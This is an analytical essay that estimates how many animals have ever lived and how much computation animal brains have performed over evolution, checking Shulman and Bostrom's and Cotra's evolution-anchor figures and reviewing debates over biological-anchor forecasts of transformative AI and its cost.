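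### *Tyrannosaurus rex*

*Absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (2021), by the palaeontologist Charles Marshall and his colleagues, estimates that about 2.5 billion *T. rex* ever lived. The estimate starts from living species, among which larger animals live at lower densities. This relationship is regular enough to suggest a density for an extinct animal of known weight. Multiplying that density by the area *T. rex* occupied gives about 20,000 animals alive at one time, and the species lasted about 127,000 generations. Counting fossils doesn't help much because, by the paper's estimate, scientists have found one for every 80 million of the animals that lived.

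That figure could be wrong by a large factor. *How many T. rexes were there?* (2021) gives a range from 140 million to 42 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wide variation in population density among living species of the same weight, and comparatively little comes from assumptions about the dinosaur itself.

In *Vital statistics, absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex*, Griebeler (2023) finds that Marshall's model gives the animal a generation time, life expectancy and reproductive rates inconsistent with those of large living reptiles, birds and mammals. According to Live Science's *1.7 billion Tyrannosaurus rexes walked the Earth before going extinct*, she thinks Marshall's team overestimated both survival and egg-laying. Her generations are longer, so fewer of them fit into the same period. IFLScience gives her result as about 90,000 generations of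 19,000 animals, or 1.7 billion in total. If the species lasted about 2.5 million years, a generation is about 20 years in Marshall's model and about 28 in hers.

Griebeler's corrected total falls well within Marshall's range, so the two estimates don't really conflict. The models differ most on generation time, but Griebeler found that this had little effect on the total because the species was assumed to cover a huge area and exist for a long time. For humans, whose population was comparatively well known, a factor of two in lifespan changed the total by tens of billions.

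The 20,000 animals in Marshall's estimate are "postjuveniles", so the young are not counted. If one hatchling in ten survived to that stage, about 25 billion *T. rexes* hatched. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but at any realistic survival rate, more hatched than the published total.

### Eggs, hatchlings and adults

In a population that stays the same size, each pair of parents leaves, on average, two offspring that live to breed. If an animal lays 20 eggs in its life, an average of 18 die before breeding, and if it lays 2,000, an average of 1,998 do. So the more eggs a species lays, the more the count of organisms depends on the life stage at which counting starts.

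Human numbers are only moderately sensitive to this. Perhaps half of all children died before the age of five for most of history, by the blogger's estimate, so counting only those who reached five would reduce 66 billion to something over 30 billion. For small animals the effect can be far larger. Take the 5 × 10^30 nematodes with an average life of three weeks, and suppose that one egg in ten hatches and that one hatched worm in a hundred reaches adulthood. The same 10^37 animal-seconds then contain:

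| What one counts | Number that ever lived |
|---|---|
| Adults only | 5 × 10^28 |
| Every worm that hatched | 5 × 10^30 |
| Every egg | 5 × 10^31 |

The three answers differ by up to a factor of a thousand, even though the worms' lifespans are the same in all three. The survey behind the soil figure supports the middle row, because most of its counts are of worms that wriggled out of the soil, a method that misses eggs.

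Whichever stage one chooses, the population and the lifespan have to refer to the same animals. Dividing a count of all hatched worms by the lifespan of an adult gives too few lives. If one worm in a hundred lives 100 days and the rest live two days, the average lifespan is about three days, and using 100 days instead makes the total too low by a factor of 34. This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually know best how long animals live when kept safe and fed.

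Counting animals that die young can also change which groups seem most numerous. The table of animals above has 3 × 10^23 fish, about a ten-thousandth of the lowest figure for land arthropods. If all those fish were adults, half of them female, and each female laid 10,000 eggs, there would be more than 10^27 eggs, which is close to the lowest figure for land arthropods. With a million eggs per female, there would be more than 10^29. Counting the eggs of mites and springtails would raise their total too, but by a smaller factor if they lay fewer eggs each.

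Whether those eggs belong in the count depends on its purpose. Baum treats each creature as a trial in evolution's search, so an egg that dies from a harmful mutation counts as an informative trial. An egg eaten by chance also counts as a trial, but it contributes almost nothing to selection. For a count of animals that could have felt something, an egg that dies before it develops a nervous system doesn't belong in the total, while a hatchling that lives for a few hours might.

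## How much computation have animal brains performed?

The amount of computation depends on only three quantities: how many neurons are alive at once, how long animals with neurons have existed, and how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron for one second. Unlike the number of lives, it doesn't depend on how long each animal lives.

Two published estimates multiply these together. Shulman and Bostrom's is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and Ajeya Cotra's is about 10^41 FLOP. They can't be compared directly because the first is a rate of computation and the second is a total.

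### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom start with the 10^25 neurons that they extrapolated from insects, which is probably 6 to 30 times too high.

The following estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying a brain into software. The amount depends on how detailed the model is. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the cell into many pieces and calculates the electrical state of each, takes another 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as single units takes 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

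Shulman and Bostrom want to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. Each second, it must simulate 10^9 seconds of activity in 10^25 neurons, or 10^34 neuron-seconds. Multiplying that by the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second gives the required speed, and multiplying the speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

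| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The fastest speed in the table gives 10^44, as Shulman and Bostrom report. At the slowest speed, their stated inputs give 10^34, a thousand times the 10^31 they report, and they don't show how they calculated 10^31.

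They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, going from 10^37 to 10^34 and then to 10^31. Or they may have used fewer neurons at the low end. If all 10^19 insects had 1,000 neurons each and nothing else counted, there would be 10^22 neurons, and at 1 FLOP/s per neuron the answer would be exactly 10^31. But they describe the whole range as the computation needed to simulate 10^25 neurons, so this explanation doesn't fit their text. Both explanations are guesses, but the range that follows from their inputs is 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a straightforward rerun was far out of reach, because it raises the lowest estimate by a factor of a thousand.

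A page later, they also describe the same range as "the number of neural computations that have been performed in our evolutionary past". This is wrong because FLOPS in their paper means operations per second. The number of computations is the speed multiplied by the length of the run, so taking 10^44 as the total gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 3 × 10^7.

### A planet of worms

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. This estimate, known as the evolution anchor, is one of several biological quantities that Cotra thought might hint at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

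She multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation at any one moment. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

She estimates the computation performed at any one moment from nematodes. She cites a range of 10^20 to 10^22 for their population and uses 10^21. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that one worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The population would then perform 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Without her two roundings, which mostly cancel out, the total would be 1.4 × 10^41 FLOP.

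The rule of about one operation per synapse per second is based on the human brain, where each synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra applies the rule to a mouse brain, which has 10^12 synapses, and gets 10^12 FLOP/s. She notes that this assumes mouse neurons fire about as often as human ones and that one firing is equivalent to the same number of FLOP in both species. The worm figure depends on both assumptions too, though a worm is much less like a human than a mouse is.

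Cotra models the average animal on a worm because she concludes that, over hundreds of millions of years, nearly all the computation took place in tiny nervous systems. Today, seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there have been billions of humans for only a very short time, while the population of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

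If 66 to 117 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 25 years each, and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s, then all human brains together have performed between 5 × 10^34 and 9 × 10^34 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of 10^41 FLOP.

The comparison shows that worms have performed more computation than humans over the long run, but not that they have performed more than the animals in between, such as copepods, insects and fish. Cotra also notes that her nematode figure leaves out other animals with similarly small nervous systems.

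She calls her worm the "average ancestor", which is also a little misleading, because nematodes are our distant cousins, not our ancestors, and most of the 10^21 worms in the population left no descendants alive today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual summary of her report in 2022, describes the anchor as covering neural computation on every branch of the animal family tree, so "average animal" would be a better name. A lineage replay would need a different and much smaller population.

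### The spread around 10^41

Cotra treats 10^41 as a rough estimate. She first gives a probability distribution to the computation evolution performed, based on uncertainty about the length of the period, the size of the population and the amount of computation in a worm, and also allows for artificial neural networks being more or less efficient than brains. She then multiplies this by a second distribution, with a median of one (no change), a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a longer tail towards small numbers. Without the longer tail, the second step alone would put about a third of the probability outside the range from 10^36 to 10^46.

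Most of this spread reflects uncertainty about how much computation an AI developer would need if evolution's total were the best available guide, rather than how much computation animal brains have performed. Someone who knew the exact number of worms and synapses in every century since the Cambrian could still be unsure how much a developer would need.

Cotra thinks that engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for example by using smaller populations or less noisy tests of fitness, which is a reason to move the middle of the distribution below 10^41. She keeps it at 10^41, partly because her total might be too low. It omits signalling in cells before true neurons existed. And for very early animals with only a few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She calls keeping the figure an easy fudge to make up for these omissions,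 and says she spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others.

### Why the two totals differ

In the table above, Shulman and Bostrom's totals start at 3 × 10^41 FLOP, only three times Cotra's. The totals are this close by coincidence, because two differences in the assumptions cancel out. Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons as Cotra, who assumes 10^21 worms with 302 neurons each. But at the bottom of their range they assume 1 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The totals still differ by a factor of three because Shulman and Bostrom assume about three times as many seconds.

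A fairer comparison uses the extremely simple neuron at 1,000 FLOP/s, which is closer to what Cotra has in mind. Then Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times hers. The gap has three sources:

- 33 times as many neurons
- 3 times as many seconds
- 30 times as much computation per neuron

Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10^23 neurons is at the bottom of the range that current surveys suggest, while Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 is well above the top. Nervous systems are also closer to 600 million years old than a billion, as Shulman and Bostrom themselves say. The difference in computation per neuron is harder to settle. Using the same figure for every neuron ignores the fact that a worm's neurons have about 25 synapses each and a human's have 1,000 to 10,000. If most of the computation needed to simulate a neuron goes into its incoming signals, 1,000 FLOP/s could be too much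 for a worm neuron and too little for a human one.

### Do insects outweigh worms?

We can test Cotra's method by applying the same rule, one operation per synapse per second, to a different animal. Insects are the natural choice because Shulman and Bostrom started from them.

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) assumes that a fruit fly's neurons have 1,000 synapses each on average. With 10^5 neurons, a fly has 10^8 synapses. If there are 10^19 insects and all of them have brains like this, then at 1 FLOP/s per synapse they perform 10^27 FLOP/s, or 10^43 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Insects alone would then have done a hundred times as much computation as the worms in Cotra's estimate.

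Most of that result comes from using a count of 10^19, which includes all land arthropods, not just insects. There are fewer than 5 × 10^17 insects. If each had a brain the size of a fruit fly's, they would perform less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, for a total below 5 × 10^41 FLOP. That limit is still five times Cotra's figure, but it is also too high, because many insects have much smaller brains than a fruit fly.

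The next table applies the rule to all the major groups, using the populations and neuron counts from the surveys. For small invertebrates, the low figure assumes 25 synapses per neuron, as in a worm, and the high figure assumes 1,000, as in the 2018 paper's fly. For fish, birds and mammals, every figure assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, based on the low end for humans.

| Animals | Alive at one moment | Synapses each | FLOP/s at one operation per synapse per second |
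|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 7,500 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^4 to 10^7 | 2.5 × 10^24 to 10^27 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^4 to 5 × 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Ants | 5 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^6 to 2.5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Other land insects | under 5 × 10^17 | 7.5 × 10^4 to 10^8 | 4 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10^10 | 10^25 |
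| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 |
| Wild birds and mammals | 2 × 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^22 to 10^23 |

The rows add up to between 2 × 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Cotra's total is about half the low end and a hundredth of the high end.

The typical animal is a nematode, as Cotra assumed, but the total computation depends on the mean, which a minority of animals with larger brains can raise a lot. Dividing the table's total by the number of animals gives a mean of 2 × 10^4 to 10^6 FLOP/s per animal, compared with 10^4 for her nematode.

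Copepods and other marine arthropods account for nearly nine-tenths of the high total. Fish account for about half of the low total, but that figure depends on a guess that the average fish has 10^7 neurons. Land insects, which Shulman and Bostrom started from, contribute little to either total. If the oceans held, on average, a tenth as many small animals over the last 600 million years as they do today, most of the total would fall by a factor of ten.

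### Operations per synapse and per brain

A figure in FLOP/s for a brain can only describe a computer that does some part of the brain's job, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two ways to get such a figure. The simpler is to count one FLOP for each time a neuron, or a connection between neurons, could fire. The other is to calculate how much computation it would take to model the activity of the brain's cells accurately.

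It takes its number from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which is also the source of Cotra's human figure. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any task that a human brain can.

He compares this to wanting to build a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. Someone could work out how many bricks would replace the steel, and that would be enough for a bridge, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. So his figures are probably sufficient, but a computer might need less computation.

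The most common way to estimate the human brain's computation is to count the signals that pass through its synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second. The estimate then depends on how many FLOP each signal counts as. At one FLOP per signal, it is 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and the top of that range allows about 50 FLOP per signal at the highest signal rate.

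Many earlier authors used the same method and got anything from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals a second to get 10^16. Bostrom, in 1998, assumed 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which he put at 10^17. Robert Freitas assumed 10^13 synapses and 10 signals a second, then divided the resulting bits into 64-bit computer words to get about 10^12. Carlsmith points out that these estimates differ mainly in how many synapses and signals the authors assumed. Since a flaw in the shared method would affect all of them, having many estimates adds little confidence.

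He also considers three methods that don't rely on counting signals:

- *Scaling up a part of the brain that computers can already imitate.* In 1988 Moravec estimated that doing the work of the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives less weight to this method, partly because the retina may not be much like the rest of the brain.
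- *Using physical limits.* Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't perform more than about 1.6 × 10^22 such operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP/s than that, although he doesn't think the argument is airtight.
- *Comparing how fast brains and computers move information around.* AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain, without having checked that brains have a similar ratio. Carlsmith had not vetted estimates of this kind.

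Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and they still don't. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central figure of 10^16 and notes that published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^17, because the question has "no canonical answer".

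Estimates for copying a brain in detail are much higher than estimates for matching what it can do. AI Impacts lists three of the 2008 roadmap's figures for a human brain: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry. According to Carlsmith, the roadmap's most extreme figure is 10^43, for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the level of detail needed for a copy was somewhere between the spiking network and the chemistry, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith suspects that the workshop's attendees were not a representative group.

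These figures suggest that the computation required could exceed even the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Their most detailed neuron model takes 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so simulating 10^11 neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The roadmap's figure for a whole brain modelled at the electrical level is about ten times higher.

### Why the level of detail matters most

The same spread appears in estimates for very small brains. The 2018 paper on insects estimates that a fruit fly's brain performs 10^9 FLOP/s if each synapse passes on ten signals a second and each signal requires one operation. Its author thinks that models this simple are almost certainly not realistic enough, and gives 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a multicompartmental version, which is more than a million times higher.

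For a worm with 302 neurons, Cotra's rule gives 10^4 FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom's extremely simple neuron model gives 3 × 10^5, the Hodgkin-Huxley model gives 3.6 × 10^8, and Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed model gives about 4 × 10^12. With 10^21 worms over 10^16 seconds, nematodes alone would contribute 10^41, 3 × 10^42, 4 × 10^45 and 4 × 10^49 FLOP to the evolutionary total, respectively.

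None of the other inputs has anything like this effect.

| Input | Range | Largest effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 to 3 × 10^16 seconds | 3 times |
| Neurons alive today | 3 × 10^23 to 10^25 | about 30 times |
| Synapses per neuron in small invertebrates | 25 to 1,000 | 40 times |
| Average past population of marine animals | a hundredth of today's to the same as today's | 100 times |
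| Computation per neuron | 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 10^10 times |

Some of these uncertainties overlap, since the number of synapses partly determines how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. Still, learning how much detail that simulation needs could narrow the estimate far more than better surveys of soil and sea, which could narrow it by two or three orders of magnitude at most.

Neuroscientists may be able to find out by experiment which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls this a central unresolved question and recommends studying it in three small animals: *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. These are also the right animals for estimating how much computation brains have performed over evolution, because nematodes, arthropods and fish account for almost all of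 it.

Researchers published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, but models based on it still reproduce only specific behaviours. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, so computing power isn't the main obstacle for small animals. Modellers lack data on how strong each connection is, how the neurons respond to one another, and how chemicals change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons.

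How much detail a rerun needs also depends on its purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the brain's internal process. Selection acts on what an animal does, so a rerun that aims only at intelligence could plausibly use simple neurons, as long as they can support the abilities being selected for. However, mutations change how neurons work, so the mechanism determines which changes in behaviour small mutations can produce. If the smooth path from worms to humans depended on some property of real cells that a simple model lacks, a rerun with simple neurons could need little computation but fail.

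Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to match a brain's performance, so his figures fit the kind of rerun that takes less computation. His central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain works out to 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. Applying that rate to every synapse in the table of animals gives 2 × 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP, if past populations were as large as today's. The low end would rise to 2 × 10^47 if a human brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it needs more than that. But his estimates are for human brains, and nobody knows whether imitating a worm's synapse takes more or less computation than imitating a human's.

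## Could anyone afford that much computation?

In 2012 the world's most powerful supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Moore's law is the tendency of chips to hold more components over time, and so to compute more for the same money. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years.

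At that rate, 10^16 FLOP/s would grow to 10^31 in a century, just enough for the smallest rerun in their published range. If the bottom of the range is really 10^34, as their inputs imply, the wait is about 120 years, and for the top it is nearly 190. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, spread over one year, comes to 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, which the trend would reach around 2130.

Supercomputers have kept roughly to that pace. El Capitan, which led the world ranking in 2025, runs at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 170 times the speed of the K computer 13 years earlier. Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledged that more machines, specialised chips or longer runs could increase the available computation by a few orders of magnitude.

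### One hypothesis among six

Cotra wanted to know when AI developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative system. Training adjusts the numbers inside an AI system until it does its task well, and it usually takes far more computation than using the finished system. She set out six hypotheses about how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, each based on a biological quantity, and gave each a probability.

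Three of the hypotheses involve a network that performs about as much computation as a human brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is how much experience the system needs before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. In the table, the medians come from the Epoch AI summary, and the weights are Cotra's.

| Hypothesis | What training is compared to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
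| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
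| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Something larger still | not estimated | 10% |

The 10 per cent in the evolution row is the probability that a developer would need about as much computation as evolution used. Cotra's probability that this much would be enough is about 90 per cent, because it also includes the five hypotheses that require less computation. She thought someone could defend a 25 per cent chance that even evolution's total would fall short, but did not see how anyone would defend 50 per cent or more.

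One of her reasons was AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the computer game StarCraft using about 10^23 FLOP. The world's animals would perform that much in a fraction of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Another reason was that 10^41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Most experts had never considered a training run of that size, so she thought few could be confident it would fail.

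The AlphaStar comparison is fair evidence that training beats evolution at particular tasks, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. StarCraft is one narrow skill, while the animals in the total also had to find food, mates and shelter in a world nobody had simplified for them.

### A ceiling or a prediction

Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had asked Cotra for the report. In the "Bounding vs. pinpointing" section of *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects to the impression that her report assumes developers will reach transformative AI with today's machine learning methods. Read as a bound, her figures limit how much computation the problem could take but leave open how anyone will solve it. Epoch AI similarly treats the date when training one enormous model becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, because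 that approach relies so heavily on brute force.

The evolution anchor works better as an upper bound than the other five, because evolution did produce human intelligence. But 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if a second run of the same size would probably succeed too, and if simulating the animals' surroundings adds little computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists critics of each assumption who would raise the figure.

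Cotra relied heavily on evolution's total as a ceiling. In the last row of the table, where transformative AI would need more computation than that, she assumed that nobody would build it this century.

### Does biology tell engineers anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can supply 20 watts to a program. We know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thought they must use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we understand how brains compute less well than how they use energy.

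Yudkowsky also had a precedent. In 1988 Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match a brain, and forecast human-level AI by 2010. Computing power reached that point in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with it. Cotra's defenders could reply that Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run such a system and left out the far larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky thought this omission showed that Moravec did not know how such a system would work, and he thought Cotra did not know either.

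Karnofsky answered that he would want a forecast in watts too, as one tool among several, if power behaved as computation has. That would mean AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, started to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and were now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's.

Shulman defended the emphasis on computation by pointing to the history of AI. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and he thought hardware accounted for more of the progress. He also thought more computing power helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments and because some algorithms only become attractive on large machines.

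Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that old methods could match new ones just by using more computation. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, an old way of searching through a game's moves, could equal the Go program AlphaGo on any sensible amount of extra hardware. Mark Xu replied that each method has a range in which more computation helps, and that new methods mostly extend the range. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, gave figures for chess. To win the 1995 computer championship, modern software would have needed about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut spending on computation by a factor of well over 1,000. But the old software could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic machine, so by that measure software looks much more important than hardware.

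If evolutionary algorithms stop improving beyond some amount of computation, a developer could run one for 10^41 FLOP and get nothing like a human. On Earth, variation and selection kept producing new abilities at that scale at least once, under natural conditions. Nobody has shown that they would do so for a simulated population in a simplified world.

Kosoy's summary of Xu's reply supports treating the anchor as an upper limit. If evolution used the best possible algorithm, engineers will match it once they have as much computation, and if it used a worse one, they will match it sooner. Yudkowsky did not expect training to need that much computation either. When he reluctantly offered a comparison, he placed the requirement somewhere between a human childhood and all of evolution, and expected new methods to move it towards childhood.

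Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, accepted the framework but cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10 to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. This makes it less likely that a developer would need as much computation as evolution used, which brings the forecast date forward slightly, but it doesn't change how much computation a rerun would take. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn argues that the bio anchors report as a whole gives too little weight to early dates. He added in December 2023 that his median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

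### The forecast's record

Cotra's combined model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that the 2052 date was about twenty years too late. He says that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that Cotra had moved her own date to 2040 by 2022.

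He blames one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower, with a halving every two or three years. Later research found that the rate differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and AI developers were working on hard ones.

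Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into one measure, "effective compute", which multiplies the computation available by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander reports that in 2025 John Crox checked a later version of Cotra's model and found effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, where the forecasters had expected about 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives a growth rate of about 12-fold, against an expected 2.5-fold. With the new figures, Crox's version of the model predicts human-level AI in about 2030.

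The evolution anchor had almost no part in this error. Alexander finds that the estimates barely change if one drops every hypothesis except the most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He also misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but this doesn't affect his argument. The anchor mostly affected the late end of the forecast. When Alexander tried his own settings in the model's spreadsheet in 2022, the evolution anchor alone implied that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* dismissed questions about how fast its cost would fall, because "we are never going to get to the evolution anchor anyway".

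*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) treats the anchor as a sign that the method was broken. More than 90 per cent of the total comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved, and such a figure should make readers doubt the method's other estimates. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the estimates have no connection to the answer.

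The objection is strong against the anchor as a prediction of how much computation AI developers will need, but weaker against it as an estimate of the computation for a full replay, which would include the worms because they were part of evolution. The 90 per cent figure is also doubtful, since counts of copepods and fish suggest that nematodes may account for half of the total or much less.

### Fifty seconds of evolution

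Developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders estimate it. In September 2025, the highest published estimate for any training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By Alexander's figures, the computation in the largest runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. If that has continued, the largest run a year later used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform about 10^25 FLOP every second. The 2025 run therefore used about as much computation as the world's animals perform in 50 seconds, and the larger run about as much as they perform in a little over three minutes.

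Systems trained with roughly this much computation can do some tasks that take skilled people hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about three hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, about the longest it can measure reliably with its current tasks. The amount of computation used to train GPT-5 is uncertain, but the *Contra* post estimates that it was no more than about ten times the amount used for GPT-4.

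Developers have built systems with a wide range of abilities using at least a hundred trillion times less computation than evolution's total. This is good evidence that useful AI doesn't require rerunning evolution. But no system has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so how much computation transformative AI needs is still unknown.

The success of language models does not change the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for a rerun, which comes from counting animals and synapses. Today's language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they start from what evolved brains have already worked out. A simulation that starts with worms has no such text to learn from.

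If the number of operations kept growing 3.6-fold a year from 5 × 10^26, it would pass 10^41 around 2051. This assumes that developers can keep increasing their spending for another quarter of a century. Effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, would pass 10^41 in about 14 years, around 2039, if it kept growing 10.7-fold a year from the same starting point. But much of that growth comes from better ways of training networks on data, which don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm.

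### The price in dollars and joules

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a rerun of 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times the value of everything the world produces in a year.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after about 50 years at a millionth of its starting level. The rerun would then cost 10^18 dollars, or ten thousand years of today's world output. She also assumed that nobody would spend more than 1 per cent of the largest country's annual output on a training run. With 3 per cent growth a year, that limit would reach about 2 trillion dollars by 2100, enough to buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP, or about 1/500,000 of what the rerun needs. In her model, better algorithms could make up the difference. In a full replay, they could do so only by simulating each neuron with less computation, because a run that skipped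 animals would no longer be a full replay.

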